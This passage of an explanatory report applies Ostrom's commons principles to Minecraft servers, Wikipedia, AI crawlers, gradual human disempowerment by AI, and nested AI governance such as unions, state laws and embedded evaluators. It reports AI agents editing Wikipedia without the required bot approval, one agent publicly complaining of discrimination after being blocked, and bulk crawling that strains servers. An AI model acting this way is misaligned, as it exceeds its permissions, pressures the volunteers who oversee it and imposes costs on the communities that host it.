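Groups of countries can also act together without waiting for everyone. The European Union now charges for the carbon emitted in making some imports, including steel and cement. This reduces leakage, because a factory gains less by moving abroad, and gives other governments a reason to set their own carbon price and keep the revenue at home. The charge resembles the trade measures that helped the ozone treaty, but exporting countries had no vote on it, and many developing countries objected to it in Antalya. As such measures come closer to solving the free-rider problem, they can move further from Ostrom's third principle, that the people affected by a rule should help to make it.

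## How do online communities of thousands or millions govern themselves?

Online communities are far more numerous than treaties or fishing commissions, and many run on the same software, so researchers can compare thousands of them to see how self-governance changes as a group grows. The software also records who did what and when, whereas Ostrom had to rely on what fieldworkers had written down. Most members are strangers to one another, and someone who dislikes the rules can switch to another community in a minute.

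### Five thousand Minecraft servers

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things in a shared virtual world. Anyone can run a server that hosts such a world, and many who do are unpaid amateurs. For *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2018) contacted 370,000 servers several times a day between 2014 and 2016. They were left with 5,216 after excluding large professional servers and any that had disconnected, lasted less than a month or did not report all their rules.

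Players share a server's memory, processing power and bandwidth, which soon run short. A basic server can struggle with only two people, and server owners are advised to add a gigabyte of memory for each extra player. Vandals can also wreck what other people have built. Administrators deal with these problems by installing plugins, small programs that enforce rules automatically. One protects players' belongings from theft, another limits the size of the world to save disk space, and a third keeps a public history of every object.

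Frey and Sumner measured a server's success by the size of its core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. They compared this size with the maximum number of players the administrator had set. A core group of four was a success on a server meant for four people, but not on one meant for 100.

Servers with a higher maximum size had more plugins. Among larger servers, core groups were larger on those with more plugins and on those whose plugins covered more kinds of problems. The evidence is stronger for the number of plugins, because the effect of covering more kinds of problems disappeared when Frey and Sumner tested all the features together.

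Administrators of larger servers also relied more on plugins that give them extra powers. In their abstract, Frey and Sumner list this as a feature of large successful communities, and they suggest that players prefer a strong administrator. But they found no significant link between these plugins and success, even on larger servers.

The median maximum was six players per server, the median core group was one player, and half of the servers lasted no more than eight weeks. The highest maximum was 284 players, so the study provides little evidence about groups of thousands. The results are also correlations, and administrators may install more rules because their servers are already popular.

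The servers are also a poor example of self-governance in Ostrom's sense, because the founder makes all the decisions by default. Players who object can move elsewhere and keep their friends, since their identities carry over between servers. Frey and Sumner think competition for players can make even an autocrat govern well, though one player's departure matters less to an administrator as the group grows.

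### Wikipedia and the eight principles

Volunteers have been writing Wikipedia since 2001, and it now has editions in about 300 languages. The Wikimedia Foundation, a charity, runs the servers. The text is a public good, while server capacity and the volunteers' time are more like common-pool resources.

The English edition has some version of most of Ostrom's principles.

| Principle | Arrangement on English Wikipedia |
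|---|---|
| 1 Boundaries | Almost anyone may read and edit, but administrators can block people and protect pages. |
| 2 Fit and proportion | The edition writes most of its own rules. Readers owe nothing in return for what they use. |
| 3 Collective choice | Editors make and change rules in public discussions that any of them can join. |
| 4 Monitoring | Each page has a public history of changes, which volunteers and programs check. |
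| 5 Graduated sanctions | Editors usually warn people first. Administrators then block those who persist, often for longer each time. |
| 6 Dispute settlement | Editors argue on a page's discussion page, then on public noticeboards. An elected Arbitration Committee hears the hardest cases about conduct. |
| 7 Right to organise | The foundation leaves most rules to the editors, but it can also ban people itself. |
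| 8 Nesting | Volunteers form projects on particular topics within each language edition, and the editions share servers and some global rules. |

Wikipedia's page histories make monitoring easy by letting anyone see what an edit changed and restore the earlier version in a few clicks. Repairing vandalism can therefore take less effort than committing it. Software reduces the work further. ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes probable vandalism, broke down four times in 2011. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that bad edits took almost twice as long to undo during these outages, although volunteers eventually dealt with them.

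Penalties are harder to make effective among strangers. A block can worry someone who has spent years building a reputation under one name, but a vandal can open a new account with no record.

Nesting has helped the larger community correct a local elite in at least one serious case, though slowly. From about 2011, a group of nationalist administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia, slanted its articles and blocked critics. In 2020, almost a decade later, editors from across the Wikimedia projects agreed to ban the most powerful of them.

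A higher level of governance can overreach. In 2019, the Wikimedia Foundation banned an administrator of English Wikipedia from the site for a year without showing the editors its evidence. After protests, the foundation let the elected Arbitration Committee review the case. The committee lifted the ban but did not restore the administrator's powers.

### The first members keep their influence

English Wikipedia's rules have multiplied, but the oldest still dominate. Bradi Heaberlin and Simon DeDeo (2016) studied how its network of rules and norms developed over 15 years and found that the earliest users wrote the central norms, and that later norms developed around those.

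More rules can help a growing community, because many newcomers don't know its customs. Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modular Politics* that rules can also drive newcomers away. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell after 2007. Halfaker and colleagues (2013) attributed part of the decline to the rejection of newcomers' edits, often with automated tools. They also found that the rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors. Software that reduces the work of monitoring may therefore have made it harder to recruit future monitors.

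The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that any large organisation ends up controlled by a small group, whose interests drift away from those of the other members. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested it on 683 of the largest wikis (websites written by their users) hosted by the company Wikia, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

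As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors multiplied the odds by 0.81. If this is the natural logarithm, the odds fall by about 35 percent when a wiki grows from 100 contributors to 800. Existing administrators also did more of the work of running the wiki, and they undid more edits by experienced contributors. A 1 percent increase in accounts went with a 5 percent increase in these reversals, even when experienced contributors made the same number of edits. This relationship can hold only for small changes, since otherwise doubling the number of accounts would multiply the reversals by about 30.

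Wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators as they grew, although a larger wiki probably needs more administration. Founders may know best how to do this work, but that does not explain why appointments would become less likely as the work increased. Power also became concentrated in fairly small wikis. About 95 percent of the observations came from wikis with no more than 793 accounts, not many more than the 600 people of Törbel. If these wikis are typical, oligarchy can develop long before a group has millions of members.

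Size may not be the only cause. Schneider and colleagues point out that most community software gives administrators unchecked power and has no built-in elections, juries or term limits, so groups that want these have to build them. Some have, including the volunteers behind the Debian operating system, but Schneider and colleagues regard these groups as exceptions. Shaw and Hill also found that some wikis were more democratic than others, though they could not say why.

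### Fewer readers and more machines

Wikipedia needs visitors because some of them become editors or donors. Its human page views from March to August 2025 were 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Wikimedia Foundation partly blamed AI summaries in search engines. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donations, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reported.

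Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated the effect of the AI summaries that Google began showing all American users in May 2024. They compared visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions, whose readers mostly did not get the summaries by default until 2025. By the end of 2024, visits to the English articles had fallen by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. Americans account for around 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic, so if the whole loss came from them, their visits fell by 12 to 14 percent.

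Google disputes this way of measuring the effect, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). A lost visit may also matter little if the reader only wanted to check a date. In an interview reported by InternetUA, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales called the overall fall in human traffic significant but not catastrophic (*Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026).

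AI has affected online communities in different ways. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, after ChatGPT appeared. Discussion groups on Reddit received more comments after Google introduced AI summaries in its search results, perhaps because the summaries often link to those groups.

Automated programs called crawlers copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Wikipedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, so delivering them takes few resources. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. Bots make 35 percent of page views but cause 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic, according to slides by Wikimedia. A bot's page view therefore causes about three and a half times as much of this traffic as a person's.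 Aggressive crawlers have also strained many open-source software projects, for which suing is not a practical option, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025).

AI agents can try to edit sites as well as copy from them. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests and might have contributed to a partial outage in May. It said the agents had also tried to edit without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots, and that some of these edits were meant to make a citation tool fetch data from other sites. The investigation found no evidence that agents stole information or used the sites to coordinate (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

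### Machine-written articles

A chatbot can produce an article much faster than a volunteer can check it. If writing one takes a minute and checking its sources takes half an hour, one careless contributor can keep 30 volunteers busy. An article on a beetle called *Estola albosignata* cited real but off-topic German and French sources, and the French one was about a different creature.

The problem also reaches Wikipedia through its sources. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the French outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). In response, Wikimedia France and Next created a moderation tool (Truong, *IA et faux médias*, 2026).

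Wikipedia editors have responded with new rules. In 2025, the English edition let administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that meet certain criteria, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. In March 2026, it banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for light editing of a person's own text. The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

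Volunteers enforcing the English rule should still start by talking to the suspected contributor and explaining the rules, then take cases they cannot resolve to a public noticeboard, according to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. A high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify quick deletion, because detectors make mistakes, but they are useful for deciding what to check. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports that text flagged by one detector is likely to contain claims that its sources don't support.

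A warning works less well if the contributor is a program. In 2026, Wikipedia editors blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, and it then published posts complaining of discrimination. Its operator called the ban an overreaction and admitted he "might have suggested" that the agent write about it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*. Blocking an agent protects the encyclopedia permanently only if it also changes the operator's behavior.

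### When the heaviest user is an outsider

Claessens (2026) observes in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that AI companies draw heavily on Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or money. This violates Ostrom's principle that benefits should be in proportion to contributions (2B). But a community can demand contributions only if it can refuse access to those who don't contribute, so the more basic failure is in user boundaries (1A), which Wikipedia chose to have almost none of. That did little harm when a typical outsider read a few pages, but a company that copies millions of them can impose real costs.

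Wikipedia cannot easily put a boundary around its text because its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the articles, even for profit, as long as they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. It can protect its servers more easily. Wales said in June 2026 that AI companies should pay their fair share, that several large technology companies had signed agreements, and that Wikipedia was starting to block badly behaved crawlers. The foundation's paid service offers companies faster and more reliable access, while the articles remain free.

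This boundary works only if the foundation can recognise the companies' programs, and some crawlers imitate human readers. The foundation has therefore asked AI companies to make their systems easy to identify. It is in a similar position to the water producers in Los Angeles, who needed a court to bind the companies that refused to cooperate. Editors can write rules for one another but have little power over a company that doesn't care what they think of it.

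Other groups want to change the licences. The Sharing Shift, a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation, is developing licences and forms of governance that would create "enforceable boundaries" without ending open sharing. These boundaries could also keep out people the commons was meant to serve, such as students and archivists. In *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, Fines Schlumberger (2026) compares the pressure on digital commons to enclosure, the historical fencing-off of common land.

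### Who made the new rules?

English Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text applies to everyone who edits the site. Just over 40 editors took part in the discussion that approved the ban, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). If the site had only 40,000 regular editors, that would be about one in a thousand.

The discussion was open, so the ban arguably satisfies Ostrom's third principle, which requires only that most people affected can take part. Support was overwhelming, and other editors can still ask to change the rule. However, the 40 were neither elected nor chosen at random, so they may not have represented the rest. People who had spent months cleaning up AI-written text had the strongest reason to turn up, while a newcomer who relied on a chatbot to write in a second language might not have known about the discussion.

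Software has made it much easier for large groups to monitor their members, but it has helped them less with making rules together. One volunteer can check an edit on behalf of millions of readers, but an online discussion, like a village meeting, still gets longer with every person who joins.

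## Is the loss of human influence to AI a commons problem?

Wikipedia's editors have a say in its rules partly because the site could not run without their unpaid work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that much of people's influence over economies and governments also comes from being needed, and that AI could slowly remove that need. Companies, officials and consumers could replace people one job or decision at a time because AI was cheaper or better, without any AI system seizing power, until people could no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

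### How replacing people could weaken their influence

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of national output. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

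A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, but an automated force might not. Even tax collection depends on most people cooperating. The paper cites Margaret Levi on this point, and Ostrom borrowed Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance. Culture could change in a similar way. Customs that ruined the communities practising them used to die out, but AI systems could keep spreading a harmful idea without a healthy community to sustain it.

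A remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, this replaces lost wages, but people then depend on the government for their living while it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on what AI may decide or own, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

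Some companies have clearly begun replacing people with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But layoffs don't show that the public has lost influence over companies or governments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI rather than against AI alone. If the people in those teams let the AI's values shape the work, and the teams still win, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values while people remain nominally involved.

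### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Tom Davidson, in rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if AI did all the work, the income would go by default to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax any earnings that AI systems kept. He thinks power would more likely end up with a few owners, executives and officials. He estimates that all humans losing power even though AI reliably does what people want is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't.

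Owning capital may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example fits Davidson's view at least as well.

This disagreement affects whether Ostrom's theory applies at all. Owners and ministers would have a reason to accept limits, like Hardin's herders, if they too eventually lost control, but not if they gained what everyone else lost. Davidson thinks leaders who saw that they were losing power could probably agree to stop it, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. This implies, though he doesn't put it this way, that the version of the problem most like a commons might need an agreement among dozens of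 people, not millions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which humans lose influence to AI include feedback that speeds up the loss but leave out resistance that could slow it. He expects protest movements, countermovements and perhaps major conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. His historical parallels make passivity on this scale look implausible, but they can't show that resistance would succeed or come early enough.

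### What would the shared resource be?

Few authors have applied Ostrom's principles to AI, and most of those have considered a resource other than human influence. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a community shares data, computing power or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). *From Firms to Computation* treats the eight principles as "alignment operators" that reduce destructive competition within a group. The Raccoon People's newsletter *The Labor commons* (2026) comes closer, describing the American labour market as an ungoverned commons in which employers exhaust the workers they depend on. That is almost the reverse of gradual disempowerment, in which employers stop depending on workers.

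None of these works treats human influence itself as the resource. Three ways of doing so follow, all of them extrapolations from Ostrom's theory.

One way to treat the loss of human influence as a commons problem is to see influence as a shared stock that shrinks each time AI replaces a person. Estlund (2023), in *Losing Leverage*, argues that workers' power depends partly on how easily employers can replace them. If a port automates half of its cranes, the remaining operators can no longer shut it down by striking. Influence therefore seems to have both features of a common-pool resource, since a firm that replaces its staff leaves other people with less leverage, and it is hard to stop firms from replacing staff.

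The comparison is weaker on the question of who uses the resource. A fisher wants the fish, but a firm that replaces its staff wants lower costs, and the influence its workers lose may not pass to anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it without AI gaining it. Voters and strikers, meanwhile, exercise their influence without depleting it. A boundary rule (1A) for human influence would therefore have to specify who may replace workers, for example by requiring a permit.

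The second reading treats human participation as a public good that nobody is paid to maintain. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes deliberation as a public good that weakens if people stop practising it. The problem resembles the upkeep of a shared canal, in that a public agency that keeps people in charge of its decisions bears the delay and expense, while the whole country benefits from having people who still know how to govern. Jury service already solves a similar problem by making citizens take their turn, although a judge sitting alone would often be quicker.

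Sahoo proposes reserving some major decisions for people and setting up nested forums where regions, industries and generations debate their values. In his simulation, more conventional safeguards, such as ways to contest an AI's decision, delayed an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. Those numbers depend on the mechanisms he built into the model, so they are not a forecast.

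People can also take part in government without influencing it, as when a minister signs whatever an AI system recommends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from effective influence for this reason, though it adds that depending on AI does not necessarily disempower people.

On the third reading, the loss of influence is a harmful side effect, like the carbon dioxide from heating a house. This reading seems to fit best because it doesn't require the firm to want anyone's influence, or to be harmed when people lose it.

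### One firm and 50 million people

If a firm with 1,000 owners saves $2 million a year by replacing 100 of its staff with AI, each owner gains $2,000 a year. The change also makes employers and officials slightly less dependent on people in general. If each of the country's 50 million people would pay 10 cents a year to undo that, the total loss of leverage is worth $5 million a year, but the owners together bear only $100 of it.

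Now suppose 10,000 firms do the same, each with different owners.

| Who | Yearly gain from lower costs | Yearly loss of leverage | Net result per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million owners | $2,000 | $1,000 | Gain of $1,000 |
| 40 million other people | $0 | $1,000 | Loss of $1,000 |
| Everyone, if all held equal shares | $400 | $1,000 | Loss of $600 |

The country as a whole loses $30 billion a year, but the owners are better off than if no firm had replaced anybody. If ownership were spread evenly, everyone would be in the herders' position. Each person would lose $600 and have a reason to vote for a limit, though each firm would still gain by evading it. The figures are invented and leave out lost wages, but owners gain whenever their savings exceed their own share of the harm.

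Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a related problem in which automation does hurt the firms, because workers who lose their pay buy less. In their example, AI costs 30 percent as much as a worker, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products. A firm that replaces $100 of wages saves $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35. If there are ten firms, it bears only $3.50 of the lost sales. As long as some tasks are too hard to automate, the ten firms automate 1.9 times as much as would maximise their combined profits.

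In this model, a voluntary agreement fails because each firm gains by breaking it, whatever the others do. A universal basic income supports the people who lose their jobs but does not change this incentive, while a tax on automation equal to the part of the loss that each firm ignores does change it. However, the firms choose only once, so the model cannot include the repeated dealings and mutual monitoring that sustained the agreements Ostrom studied. The model also concerns the loss of customers, which firms have more reason to care about than citizens' loss of leverage.

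### What farm pollution and faulty code can teach

Researchers who study pollution have already tried to extend Ostrom's theory to shared harms. In *The Promise of Collective Action for Large-Scale Commons Dilemmas*, Yoder, Wagner and colleagues (2022) think pollution fits the theory badly because people aren't competing to take from a pool of valuable goods, and the algae that feed on a farmer's fertiliser affect people downstream instead of the farmer.

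Yoder and colleagues suggest that the eight principles are one way to do three more general tasks: making people notice a problem, getting them to take part in solving it, and keeping them to what they agreed. The last column of the table applies these tasks to AI, which Yoder and colleagues do not discuss.

| Task | Principles that help in a small commons | Example from farm pollution | Possible counterpart for AI |
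|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 | A joint report card for Australia's Murray–Darling basin connected pollution with its distant effects. | Each industry publishes yearly figures on which decisions people still make. |
| Taking part | 2, 3 and 7 | A French farm cooperative ran a programme to reduce pesticide use. | Unions and professional bodies help decide where AI may replace people. |
| Complying | 4, 5, 6 and 8 | Florida farmers had to cut phosphorus pollution as a group and saw yearly results for each farm. | Firms share a legally binding target and see one another's results. |

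The French cooperative enrolled more than two-thirds of 180 eligible farmers within a year, and 90 percent of those who enrolled met their targets, even though the cooperative made money from selling pesticides. In Florida, pressure from other farmers reduced the need for inspectors. But both schemes carried out a policy the government already wanted. With AI, the government would be one of the organisations replacing people, so it might be less willing to enforce such a scheme.

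Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, are more optimistic about the original list. They study "negative commons", where a group shares something it wants less of and must control what people add rather than what they take. They compared efforts to keep faulty code out of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste such as discarded electronics. They found all eight principles in the Linux community and large gaps under the treaty.

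A maintainer, who is responsible for one part of the code, must approve a change before it enters the main version of Linux. In 53 email discussions of rejected changes from 2025, the most common response was to suggest a fix. Penalties can become much harsher. In 2021 the community banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address because researchers there had deliberately submitted faulty code.

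The Basel Convention has 191 parties but no means of enforcing its rules. Exporters can pass off scrap as used goods, and the informal workers who handle much of the waste are not represented in the negotiations. Zhou and Ianchenko call this a "broken nest" because the international rules are often disconnected from what happens locally. Schemes in the Netherlands and Brazil that involved local people worked better.

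Linux and electronic waste differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show that Ostrom's principles made the difference, and Zhou and Ianchenko did not measure how much bad code or waste either system prevented. Linux also has an advantage that would be hard to copy, because its maintainers can refuse a faulty change before it does harm. A firm usually needs no outsider's approval to replace a clerk with software, so in that respect the loss of human influence is more like electronic waste.

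### A loss that is hard to measure

No indicator of human influence is as simple as the milk of Törbel's cows. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Any of these could mislead. For example, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, and that policies that increase the share can lower wages.

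A single measure of human influence would also hide who was losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence, and acknowledges that a score doesn't show how influence is distributed. Chin and colleagues similarly say that one group can have control while another has lost it. For example, AI might help a company's managers control more than ever while its staff control less.

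An army's explicit chain of command may not make losses of control easier to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses could go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority, and calls for research to define the problem formally.

Monitors (4A) could track something easier to count, such as whether a named person approved each loan refusal. A bank could then comply by paying someone to approve the refusals without reviewing them.

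### Penalties that get weaker with each offence

Workers and consumers have a harder time penalising a company for replacing people with AI than a guard in Valencia had fining a water thief. The guard could impose a fine even when the canal was almost dry, but strikes and boycotts depend on the leverage that replacement removes. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people can refuse to do the work, but that this matters only while the system needs them.

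Suppose a ten-day strike would cost a firm $10 million if it could not replace anyone. The strikers want a limit on further automation, and accepting it would cost the firm $3 million. If AI can do 20 percent of their work, the strike costs $8 million, so giving in is cheaper. At 90 percent, the strike costs $1 million and the firm can ignore it. The threat stops working once AI can do more than 70 percent of the work. So workers have the best chance of winning a limit early, when few of them may see the need for one.

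Graduated sanctions (principle 5) would then weaken with each offence instead of growing stronger, because each offence would leave people less able to penalise the next one. This is an inference from the two theories and applies only to penalties that depend on people's usefulness. Fines set by law could still rise with repeated offences, as long as the government remained willing to collect them.

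Governments funded by oil are an imperfect test of that willingness. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states neglect their citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries whose governments have shared oil money with citizens while giving them little political power. They may illustrate gradual disempowerment better because people could live comfortably and still have no say.

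*Resolving the automation paradox* notes that Norway is a counterexample, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work and taxes. Its experience is encouraging for countries with strong institutions that gain a new source of income, but less informative about a state that could do without its people.

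The token-tax paper proposes that governments start taxing AI use before they lose their reason to do so. Davidson argues nearly the opposite: because the problem develops slowly, people will come to understand it better and can respond more effectively later, with AI's help. He is right if people's understanding grows faster than their leverage shrinks, but nobody has measured either.

### Votes, and cheaper ways to organise

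*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The right to vote doesn't depend on being useful to an employer. Retired people have the same vote as workers, and in many democracies they have kept both their pensions and their influence. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and their governments need those workers. No country has yet tested how well elections restrain a government that needs almost nobody's labour.

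AI may also give people new leverage, because developers need information that people produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that producers bargain through guilds or other trusted intermediaries. By threatening to withhold its members' work, a guild representing 100,000 writers might be able to demand payment or conditions that one writer could not. This would work only while developers needed new material from people, and only for material they could not already copy freely, which rules out Wikipedia's articles.

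Perhaps the strongest reason for optimism is that AI could help large groups write rules together. No meeting has time to hear 15,000 citizens, but a language model could summarise what each said and point out where they agree. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports such uses but warns that people who leave their thinking to AI may become worse at forming their own opinions. It also cites evidence that conversations with AI can change how people intend to vote. It recommends that people check what the AI writes and choose among several options rather than receive just one.

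Easier organising would not remove the risk of speaking out. An AI assistant can draft a petition in seconds, but that is little help to someone who would lose their only income by signing it. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog argues that Ostrom's communities worked because their members had close ties and shared risks, and that institutions resist power only if the people inside them "can survive refusal". A comment is not evidence, but Törbel fits the argument well, since a villager who quarrelled with an official could still live off his own fields.

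## How much of a nested system for governing AI exists?

Few people can risk resisting an employer's use of AI on their own, but some can through a union. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the 11,500 film and television writers of the Writers Guild of America won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Studios must also tell writers when material they are given came from AI. The contract binds the studios but not the companies that build the AI.

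German workers have some of this power by law. In any workplace with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council, and the employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology that can monitor their work. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. But in 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts without the council's consent, because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts.

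Works councils have less power over whether AI replaces workers. If a larger employer cuts jobs because AI can do the work, the council can force it to pay compensation but not to keep the jobs.

### Cooperatives that lack computing power

People can also share ownership of the resources used to build and run AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* sorts these arrangements into five layers: data, computing power, models, energy, and knowledge such as tests and software tools. It rates how well institutions at each layer apply each of Ostrom's eight principles. The 40 ratings are one scholar's reading of the published evidence, and the paper describes them as a map rather than a measurement.

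Data has the most developed institutions. In a data cooperative, which works like a credit union, members pool their personal data, vote on the rules for using it and share the returns. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patients' records can still train a model together. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. If one hospital sends corrupted changes, the others can expel it, but they have no milder penalty. The same gap appears at every layer, and in the taxonomy, graduated sanctions and energy are the two areas with the fewest working institutions.

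Computing power is the hardest layer to share. A cooperative can follow all of Ostrom's principles and still depend on chips that a few companies control. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, which released the language model BLOOM in 2022. They wrote a licence that forbids some harmful uses, but they trained the model on a French public supercomputer, so the project depended on a grant that the state could have refused.

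Europe now has a nested system for sharing supercomputers. National centres run publicly owned machines within a European body called EuroHPC, which has also offered them for training AI since 2024. The United States has planned a similar pool, the National AI Research Resource. Both could relieve the shortage of computing power, but officials rather than users decide who gets time on the machines, so neither satisfies principle 3.

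*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that an AI commons will last only if it covers several layers, because otherwise a company can take control through a layer the members don't share. The argument is plausible, but the examples are too young to test it. BLOOM is four years old, whereas the youngest of Ostrom's lasting institutions had survived more than a century.

### Citizens' assemblies

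A citizens' assembly can include people who have no union and no data worth pooling. In 2024, Belgium chose 60 residents by lottery to discuss AI over several weekends. They gave the government recommendations, which it did not have to follow.

In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. Participants could propose any principle, but the company chose which to keep, so the process falls short of principle 3.

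### State and national law

Governments can bind every developer that does business in their territory. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, signed the same year, is closer to graduated sanctions because the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, 100 times New York's.

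The states' right to make these rules (principle 7) is in dispute. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A single national law would save companies from following up to 50 different ones. But if the federal government overrode the state laws and put little in their place, it would remove a level of governance rather than nest it within a larger one.

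### Monitors inside the companies

Safety plans and incident reports are useful only if somebody can check them. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work with "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

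The companies chose these evaluators themselves, and the terms differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Six people for four months, with limits on talking to staff |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Any non-public information, in METR's October assessment | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, and anything learned only from staff unless OpenAI confirms it |
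| What the evaluator can reveal about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions or a refusal to confirm something limit the conclusions |

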